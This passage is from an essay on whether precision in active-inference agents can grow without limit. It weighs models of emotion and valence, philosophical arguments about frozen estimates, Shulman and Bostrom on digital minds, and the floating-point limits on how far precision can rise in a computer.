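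A positive mood removes the limit. With a τ of +0.13, precision grows by about 14% before each observation adds to it. Starting from 1, it would pass a million after a hundred observations, even though the agent had learned hardly anything about the machine. Joffily and Coricelli note that an agent in a positive mood keeps relying on old information, but they don't calculate how high precision could rise as a result.

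Runaway precision is therefore possible in their model unless something keeps the agent's mood slightly low. Evolution might do this in animals, since keeping track of changes in the world helps them survive. A designer could give an agent any mood, including one that made it permanently overconfident. Even then, the agent's valence would depend on how its free energy was changing, so extreme precision would not necessarily feel extremely good.

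### Certainty without arousal

Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, use a standard map of emotion whose axes are valence (pleasantness) and arousal (alertness). They define arousal as the entropy of the agent's beliefs after an observation, and valence as the utility of an outcome minus the utility the agent expected.

If an agent is searching for an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places, the entropy of its belief is about 2.1 nats. Once the agent is certain where the object is, the entropy is zero, so it has no arousal, even if it is wrong.

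Certainty also reduces valence when things go as expected. If finding the object is worth 10 points and the agent is 50% sure it will succeed, success gives a valence of +5. If it is 99% sure, success gives +0.1 and failure gives −9.9. A designer could make these valences stronger by making success worth more, but making the agent more precise about a success that then happens would not strengthen them.

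For continuous quantities, each hundredfold increase in precision lowers entropy by 2.3 nats, and the entropy has no lower limit. Like precision, this entropy depends on units, so measuring position in millimetres instead of metres would add 6.9 nats of arousal.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, found another problem when they applied the idea to drivers. A driver sees a nearby car more precisely than a distant one, so beliefs about it have lower entropy. A car about to hit the driver would therefore cause less arousal than one far down the road. Schumann and colleagues instead measured uncertainty about whether there would be a collision. In simulations where an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane, this measure produced rising arousal and increasingly negative valence until the driver swerved.

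Their measure is bounded because uncertainty about a yes-or-no question has a maximum. It reaches that maximum at a 50% chance of a collision, and a 1% chance gives about 8% of it. But the original difficulty remains in a milder form, since a driver certain of crashing would have no arousal.

The driving example suggests that intensity depends on what a belief is about and how much is at stake, as well as how precise it is. If arousal does follow entropy, unlimited precision would produce calm. Complete uncertainty would produce the most intense arousal, and entropy has an upper limit when the list of possibilities is fixed.

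### Uncertainty about survival

Solms and colleagues' agent prioritizes one of its competing needs at a time, based on how urgent that need seems and what opportunities are available. It monitors its confidence that its actions will meet that need, and handles the others in stereotyped ways with fixed confidence. Solms and colleagues think the prioritized need is the one such an agent might feel. Similarly, a person may not notice a full bladder during a long lecture, then feel it when the lecture ends.

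An agent that derives feeling from precision would feel little if its confidence stayed high and steady. Solms and colleagues point out that an image held still relative to the eye soon fades from consciousness, and they take this as a sign that perception, like emotion, depends on felt uncertainty. In Solms's earlier theory, falling uncertainty feels good, so gaining precision would be pleasant while the rise continued. The 2026 paper also describes feelings as the agent's *state* of uncertainty, which leaves open how much feeling depends on the level of uncertainty and how much on changes in it.

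Solms and colleagues say that an agent with perfect access to its own condition would have no subjectivity. But an overprecise agent, with a precision of a million, might still be wrong about its condition. It would then have its own viewpoint but no uncertainty, and Solms and colleagues don't discuss whether it would feel anything.

They think evolution has kept animals far from perfect access to their own bodies. By their count, the human brain has about 10 million sensory neurons to monitor a body of around 30 trillion cells, and a more detailed model would use more energy than it was worth. An artificial agent might face much looser limits. On their account, it might become less capable of feeling if its sensors and computing power improved enough.

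### Precision on a budget

In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), several members of the same team studied what happens when an agent assigns more precision to an urgent need. They simulated an animal on a grid of 36 squares. It needed food, water and oxygen, and had to go underwater to drink. It received a noisy signal about each need.

"Precision" here meant the probability that a signal reported the correct level of need. In the baseline condition, this was 0.65 for each of the three signals. In the precision condition, the agent estimated which need was most urgent, and the precision of that need's signal rose to 0.90 while the other two fell to 0.525 each. The three values totaled 1.95 in both conditions, so more precision for one signal meant less for the others. Another condition left precision unchanged and made the agent value food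 or water more when it was hungry or thirsty.

| Condition | Average share of each 120-step episode survived |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 56% |
| Precision changed | 83% |
| Preferences changed | 67% |
| Both changed | 94% |

The effect of preferences alone was uncertain in these eleven grid layouts. Across 72 further layouts, both changes improved average survival, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest.

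Moving precision between signals was useful, but this agent can't show whether precision would otherwise grow without limit. A probability can't exceed 1, and Grimbly and colleagues set the lower cap of 0.90 and the total of 1.95 themselves. They also fixed policy precision, γ, at 1, so the agent's confidence in its model for action couldn't rise.

Grimbly and colleagues report a result that complicates the case against overprecision. In a test on six layouts, they kept the reliability of every signal the same and changed only what the agent assumed about it. The agent then gave the most urgent signal more precision than its reliability justified and the other two less, yet it survived for an extra 33 percentage points of the episode. A false estimate of precision can apparently help an agent that has several needs and can attend to only some of them. Grimbly and colleagues did not measure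 anything they called feeling, so their results concern survival and learning.

### Responsiveness instead of precision

In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi (October 2026) proposes basing valence on an agent's responsiveness. The Jacobian is a table of how much each of a system's actions would change if its adjustable parameters changed slightly, and its overall size measures how responsive the system is. When that size reaches zero, none of the system's actions respond any more, which for an organism roughly means death.

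Valence is the rate at which the logarithm of this size changes, counting only changes that come through the body's internal signals, such as hunger, pain or a forecast of future energy. A steady system has a valence of about zero, however responsive it is. Doubling responsiveness adds 0.69 whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. A loss counts for more than an equal gain, since falling from 2 to 1 gives −0.69 while rising from 2 to 3 gives +0.41.

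Precision has no separate role in this proposal, because the proposal doesn't require the agent to have a generative model. If precision multiplied an agent's responses, the agent could feel a rise in precision, but only if internal signals caused it. If a programmer turned the precision up from outside, the agent would become more responsive without feeling the change. In either case, the agent wouldn't feel precision that stayed high.

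Balduzzi's definition of valence includes a floor but no ceiling, so it allows endless positive valence if responsiveness keeps growing exponentially. A body makes such growth difficult to sustain. In Balduzzi's simulated body, the energy reserve *E* multiplies activity by *E* ÷ (*E* + *E*₀), which can never exceed 1. If *E*₀ is 1, a meal that raises the reserve from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a total valence of 0.61, while the same meal gives only 0.05 when the reserve starts at 1.

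Balduzzi also trained this body in two ways. When it learned to protect its reserve and tissue, it rested after an injury, and more harmful injuries hurt more. When it learned to maximise its own responsiveness, it became more active after an injury. This felt good at first by Balduzzi's measure, but the reserve soon collapsed and valence fell far below that of the body trained to protect itself. The limit came from running out of energy, so a machine with an unlimited external power supply might avoid it. But Balduzzi argues that only systems that must act to keep themselves going have valence, and so excludes language models, whose power supply doesn't depend on anything they do.

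### Can a constant state be felt?

Whether steady high precision could feel like anything depends largely on whether feelings track levels or changes. Relief is evidence that they track changes, since the end of a pain can feel good while a person is still worse off than before it began. Lasting pain, however, seems to be evidence for levels.

Balduzzi replies that weak, constant pain tends to fade, while stronger pain can intensify as the nervous system becomes more sensitive, so the signal isn't really constant. Balduzzi accepts that pain that persisted under unchanging signals would count against the theory. It would count equally against Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence, and against any reading of Hesp and colleagues' model in which the agent feels only the charge.

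## Are the costs of overprecision a ceiling or only a reason for moderation?

Theories of feeling may explain why endless precision wouldn't feel endlessly good, but most of them are compatible with precision itself rising without limit. Some costs of overprecision are severe enough to suggest that there is a limit. A cost sets a ceiling only if it makes higher precision impossible, not just unwise. Nobody seems to have defended such a ceiling in print, but debates in statistics and philosophy suggest four arguments for one.

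### Infinite precision ends learning

Cromwell's rule is never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle, because no evidence can change such a probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley advised leaving a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise, you would have to ignore samples of the cheese even if astronauts brought them back.

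For a bell-shaped belief about a constant quantity, certainty corresponds to infinite precision. The gain on any new reading is then zero, so the agent can't learn anything more.

This rules out only infinite precision. Someone who gives the theory that the moon is made of green cheese a one in a million chance needs about 20 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the theory is true, to reach even odds. Someone who gives it a one in a trillion chance needs about 40. Higher finite precision makes an agent slower to change its mind, but there is no finite value beyond which precision cannot increase.

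Even infinite precision doesn't always end learning. Suppose the agent in the drifting room has a perfect thermometer. After each reading it knows the temperature exactly, so its posterior precision is infinite. But the temperature drifts before the next reading, so the agent's forecast still has variance, and the next reading moves its belief all the way to the new temperature. Learning stops only if the forecast is infinitely precise too, which requires the agent to think the temperature can't change.

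Policy precision (γ) can get stuck in a similar way. In Hesp and colleagues' equations, an agent with infinite γ gives its favourite policy a probability of 100% both before and after it considers any finite evidence. The affective charge is then always zero, so γ can never fall. If γ is finite, strong enough evidence can still lower it.

### Influence has a limit even where precision doesn't

Gain cannot exceed 1, so an error can move a belief by at most the size of the error. In the first thermometer example, with its three-degree error, raising the sensory precision from 100 to a million would move the belief less than a hundredth of a degree further. If the strength of a feeling depends on how far an error moves a belief, that strength has a maximum however high precision goes.

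An agent's resistance to evidence can grow without limit, because the number of readings needed to change its belief about a constant temperature is proportional to the belief's precision.

A third possibility is that feeling depends on how strongly errors pull on a belief, whether or not the belief moves. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* associates precision with how strongly the neurons that signal prediction errors respond to their inputs. Neuroscientists also call this "gain", but it is a multiplier that can exceed 1, not a share.

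In the thermometer example, the belief settled at 22.4 °C, which was 0.6 degrees below the reading and 2.4 degrees above the prior estimate. Multiplying each error by its precision (1 for the reading and 0.25 for the prior) gives 0.6 both times, so the two pulls balance. If the precisions were 1,000 and 250, the belief would settle in the same place, but each pull would be 600, which is 1,000 times stronger.

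These pulls depend on units, but multiplying each one by its error gives unitless numbers, which add up to 1.8 in the original example and 1,800 in the other. For a calibrated agent, this total averages 1 at any level of precision, because its errors shrink as its precision rises. Only an overprecise agent can have an average that grows without limit. But a large total means that the agent is very surprised, and under Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence, rising surprise is unpleasant, so an agent that reached extreme intensity this way would probably be suffering.

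The ceiling on gain matters less if feeling follows changes in precision. *What is mood?* links positive states to increases in the precision with which an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, and negative states to decreases. On this view, the pleasure of becoming more certain would end once precision reached its limit, however high the gain was.

### Is a frozen estimate still an estimate?

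Suppose a designer sets an agent's precision to a million and deletes the code that would revise it. The number no longer changes in response to errors, so it may no longer be an estimate of precision. If so, the agent has no precision estimate and therefore can't have an extremely high one.

Philosophers have a similar debate about belief. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, describes the orthodox view that belief by its nature responds to evidence. Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, defends a version of this view, arguing that someone with strong evidence against a belief ought to revise it. But people are only obliged to do what their existing mental abilities allow, so they must be able to revise their beliefs. A state that they can't revise must be something else, such as an assumption or a pretence.

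Helton gives the example of Sheryl, who knows that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain injury then leaves her unable to change her mind about the day. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers and hears about the move from friends, but still turns up every Friday. According to Helton, she doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays, even though she sincerely says it is and acts on it. Helton points out that a long-running fantasy can guide what someone says and does in the same way.

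Helton counts a juror's view as a belief even if dislike of the defendant keeps the juror from seeing that the defendant is innocent, because the juror still has the ability to weigh evidence. By the same reasoning, an agent's precision could still be an estimate if a very strong hyperprior made it almost impossible to move, but not if the updating code were deleted. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016) offers some support for this distinction, since it argues that predictive brains represent the world partly on the grounds that their models let them detect their own errors.

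Other philosophers would say the frozen number is still an estimate, just a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes theories on which the content of a mental state depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has that function, so a broken estimator could still have the function of estimating. Many philosophers also think something can represent the world only if it can misrepresent it.

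Misrepresentation comes in degrees. *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2018) measures it by how far an agent's belief diverges from the one its own model implies, and discusses a separate measure of how well the belief fits the facts. Suppose a belief has the right centre but is a million times too precise. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct belief, taken in the direction such agents normally minimise, is about 6.4 nats. That is a large error, but the measure has no threshold at which a bad estimate stops being an estimate.

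An agent can also score perfectly on the internal measure while being badly wrong. The agent whose programmer set its thermometer's precision to 100 instead of 1 held exactly the belief its model implied, but the model was wrong about the thermometer.

If function decides the matter, the frozen number's history is important. If an agent learned its precision for years before someone froze it, the number plausibly keeps its old function. But if a designer typed in a million only to produce bliss, the number may never have had the function of estimating anything. These two agents could be physically identical. Defenders of function-based theories tend to accept that physically identical beings can have thoughts about different things, but it is much harder to believe that one could be in bliss while the other felt nothing.

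Helton's argument may not apply to simple machines, because it depends on rational obligations, which a thermostat presumably doesn't have. Calling a precision assumed rather than estimated also doesn't make it smaller, and a precision of a million weights errors the same way in either case.

The distinction matters most for a theory that bases feeling on the act of estimating. In *Consciousness in active inference*, incoming information means something to an agent because of what it implies for the precision of the agent's model for action. If that precision is fixed, even at a million, new information implies nothing for it, and the agent might have no feelings at all.

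### Bad predictors may not survive

Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free mud, where they can live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone could use a bar magnet to lead them upwards to their deaths. Relying entirely on one signal normally serves the bacteria well, but they have no second signal to check it against when a magnet misleads them.

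Evolution may remove creatures that trust their predictions too much, but this limits how common they are and how long they last, not how precise they can be. Suppose overprecision gives an agent an extra 1% chance of failing each day. Half of these agents would last 69 days, and about one in 40 would last a year. Until an agent failed, it could be as overprecise as its designer chose to make it.

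Natural selection also favours useful behaviour, which doesn't always require accurate beliefs. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to look for it, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Their love of red spreads because it keeps them safe, although it gives them no information about predators. Overprecision could spread the same way if it led to useful behaviour. Grimbly and colleagues' simulated animal did survive longer with a false estimate of how reliable its signals were.

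Artificial agents may face less danger than animals do. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds needn't suffer from bad weather, pollution, disease or ageing, and that an owner could immediately replace a deleted mind with a copy. An overprecise design could therefore survive however often its copies failed. But Shulman and Bostrom also expect economic pressure to replace obsolete minds with more productive ones. That would threaten an overprecise agent that had to earn enough to keep running, though not one that someone was willing to fund anyway.

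### Costs that someone can pay

For any finite precision, the expected loss from overprecision is finite, as the earlier figures for log loss showed. The loss also depends on the agent's surroundings and on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. A designer could therefore decide that the loss was worth accepting.

Suppose a designer wants both accurate forecasts and intense feelings, and believes that intensity rises with precision. If *R* is the agent's precision relative to the correct value, its extra log loss is ½(*R* − 1 − ln *R*). Suppose the designer values intensity at *b* × ln *R*, on a scale where each nat of loss costs one point. The best choice is then

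*R* = 1 + 2*b*

A designer who doesn't care about intensity chooses 1, the calibrated value. If *b* is 1, the best choice is 3, and if *b* is 1,000, it is 2,001. Every designer of this kind has an optimum, but there is no limit to how high it can be.

If the designer instead values intensity in direct proportion to precision, at *b* × *R*, there may be no optimum. For a *b* below ½, the best *R* is 1 ÷ (1 − 2*b*), which is 5 when *b* is 0.4 and 50 when *b* is 0.49. Once *b* reaches ½, every increase in precision adds more value for the designer than it takes away.

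### Four agents

If a designer fixes one of an agent's precisions at a million, the agent will either treat noise as signal or ignore evidence, depending on which precision it is. A caretaker can protect the agent from the consequences of these errors. Cromwell's rule doesn't forbid a precision of a million, because a million is finite.

This agent is easy to build, so it is a clear counterexample to any general ceiling on the value of precision. It is much less clear whether the agent would feel anything extreme. Helton's reasoning suggests that its precision isn't an estimate, and on the account in *What is mood?* it would gain nothing further once its precision had stopped rising. It would feel intensely only if intensity depended on the level of precision, regardless of how the agent reached that level.

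The sheltered agent learns its precision from experience in a noiseless world that never changes. Its predictions are always right, so its rising precision is justified and the costs of overprecision don't arise. It also passes Helton's test, because it could revise its precision, although it never has a reason to. Similarly, someone who wrongly thinks that Missoula is the capital of Montana, and never hears otherwise, still believes it as long as they would change their mind if corrected.

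How fast its precision rises depends on how it learns. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* gives a rule in which precision, ω, changes at a rate of

½(1/ω − *e*²)

where *e* is the prediction error. If *e* is always zero and ω starts at 1, precision after *t* units of time is √(1 + *t*). At one unit per second, it would take about 32,000 years to reach a million. With the gamma hyperprior from the earlier example and one observation per second, it would take 23 days. Neither rule has an upper limit, so this agent is the best case for unlimited precision that is also well calibrated. But someone has to maintain the shelter, and like the agent in the dark room, it would know very little about anything outside.

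An agent whose precision is only briefly too high loses little on average. If its precision is 100 times too high for one forecast in a thousand, it loses about 47 nats on that forecast, but only 0.047 nats per forecast overall. It would lose about twice as much by always being half as precise as it should be. A designer who looked only at average performance might never notice these brief errors, although one at the wrong moment could still make a robot hit a wall.

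A brief spike in precision can have lasting effects. If an agent in a constant room gives a single reading a precision of a million, its belief will have a precision of at least a million from then on. In the drifting room with a volatility of 0.01, the precision of its next forecast would be back below 100.

How the spike felt would depend on the agent's errors at the time. By Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence, falling surprise is pleasant and rising surprise is unpleasant. If the agent's predictions were exactly right, a millionfold rise in precision would lower its surprise by 6.9 nats, which would be pleasant, but the return to normal precision would be equally unpleasant. If its errors were their usual size, the rise would increase its expected surprise by about 500,000 nats, so the spike would begin with extreme displeasure.

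The rescaled agent's precisions look enormous only because a programmer changed the units. As with the robot that measured its position in metres or millimetres, the change doesn't affect what the agent knows or does, so it does no harm and no ceiling is needed to prevent it.

Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for the strength of preferences. Multiplying all the values an agent assigns to outcomes by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so the strength of one preference has meaning only relative to the agent's other preferences. Comparing the strength of preferences between two agents requires a further standard. They object to one such standard, giving every agent equal weight, because a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind.

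Raising γ while shrinking every option's value in proportion is also just rescaling. If the values stay the same, raising γ does change the agent, even when its choices hardly differ. Suppose one option is worth one point more than another. With a γ of 5, evidence of about 150 to 1 against the higher-valued option makes the agent indifferent between them. With a γ of 500, the evidence has to be stronger than 10²⁰⁰ to 1.

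### A feeling that takes up all of a mind's attention

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom consider a natural maximum, a feeling that captures a mind's whole attention. This maximum resembles the ceiling on gain because no feeling can take up more than 100% of a mind's attention.

Suppose an agent divides its attention among a pleasure and nine other concerns in proportion to their weights, and each of the other concerns has a weight of 1. The pleasure gets 90% of the attention if its weight is 81, 99% if it is 891, and 99.9% if it is 8,991. Its share approaches 100%, but the ratio of its weight to the combined weight of the other concerns rises from 9 to 99 to 999 and has no limit. Intensity therefore has an upper limit if it depends on the share of attention, but not if it depends on the ratio.

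Share of attention is also a poor way to compare different minds. A simple mind with only one concern would always give it full attention, so this measure would always put that mind at maximum intensity. A commenter on the forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* describes a similar case, a simple creature whose pain is always overwhelming because it can't weigh one interest against another. The commenter adds that we might not consider such a creature sentient.

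The same commenter describes a pain scale from the Welfare Footprint Project, which studies animal suffering. "Disabling" pain never leaves an animal's attention. "Excruciating" pain is worse and can make the animal behave recklessly, perhaps because it almost stops caring about the future. On this scale, pain can get worse even after it has taken up all of the animal's attention. The commenter isn't sure what could be worse than excruciating pain, except pain that makes the animal care even less about the future.

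Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger mind could contain more of this experience. Their reply doesn't depend on precision, since two copies of a blissful mind would also contain twice as much bliss as one.

In the forum post, the author doubts that maximum intensity differs between minds. It is hard to say what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's, and the author thinks one of the best solutions would make the maximum the same for everyone. The commenter objects that someone could copy a human brain and change it step by step to intensify its experiences. Another problem is that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another person's 40 times. A common scale could then match their greatest pleasures or their worst pains, but not both. The author agreed that this probably defeats the simplest version of the proposal.

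### A mind that never tires of pleasure

Boredom and tolerance weaken human pleasures, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that such a mind might be unable to function, because it could get stuck repeating the same pleasure.

Suppose an agent has two options, and one is a pleasure worth a point more than the other. If the agent's precision, γ, is high, it will almost always choose the pleasure. But if each repetition lowered the pleasure's value by 0.3 points, it would be worth less than the alternative after four repetitions, and even an agent with a γ of 500 would switch. The agent gets stuck on the pleasure because its value never falls, although high precision makes this worse.

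A mind might also function well without ever feeling bad. Shulman and Bostrom mention David Pearce's idea that engineered minds could run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full range of pain and pleasure. Choices depend on the differences between options, so adding 1,000 points to every option wouldn't affect what an agent did. If pleasure corresponds to the value of an option, a designer could raise it everywhere without making the agent less capable. This wouldn't work if pleasure corresponds to γ, because γ multiplies the differences between options.

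The forum post concedes that a mind stuck on one intense pleasure might still have an extremely good life if only pleasure and pain matter. If a good life needs a balance of different things, such as friendship and achievement, the mind might do worse than a human. Getting stuck doesn't limit the pleasure in either case. It is a good reason not to give such a mind a job, but a caretaker could keep the mind running.

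### Where a computer stops counting

Computers impose a different kind of limit. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common way to store values in a program, can be as large as about 3.4 × 10³⁸ but has only 24 binary digits of accuracy. Just above 16,777,216, neighbouring values are two apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between two values, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. If an agent stores its precision in this format and each thermometer reading adds 1, the precision stops growing at that value.

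| Format | Where repeatedly adding 1 stops | Time at one reading per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,048 | 34 minutes |
| 32-bit | 16,777,216 | 194 days |
| 64-bit | about 9 quadrillion | about 285 million years |

The agent's temperature estimate would stop changing even sooner. Near 20 °C, neighbouring 32-bit values are about two millionths of a degree apart, so the computer rounds away any change smaller than about one millionth of a degree. After slightly more than a million readings in the constant room, a one-degree error no longer changes the estimate. Once precision stops growing at 16,777,216, only an error of more than 16 degrees can change the estimate. On a real computer, learning can therefore end while precision is still finite.

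In *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026) call this total stagnation and show that it can happen when a program keeps adding amounts that stay constant or shrink. When they used 32-bit numbers to add the first four million terms of the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, about 1.9 million of the additions had no effect.

A wider format raises the limit, and two other methods reduce the error. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average. At 16,777,216, half of the additions would raise the total by two and the rest would leave it unchanged. In a test with 2.5 million terms of the same series, this reduced the error from about 0.6% to 0.008%. Compensated summation keeps track of what rounding has removed and adds it back later.

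Stagnation depends on the size of each addition relative to the total. If each reading added 100 to the precision, the 32-bit total would reach about 2.1 billion before it stopped growing. Under the rule that took 32,000 years to reach a million, the additions keep shrinking, so with one update per unit of time the precision would stop at 4,096. A programmer could avoid stagnation by setting the precision directly to 10³⁰.

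A computer with finite memory can store only a finite number of different values, but the programmer decides what those values stand for. If a 32-bit number stores the logarithm of precision instead of precision itself, the largest precision it can represent is *e* to the power of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Finite memory therefore limits how many levels of precision a machine can distinguish, but not how high the highest level can be.
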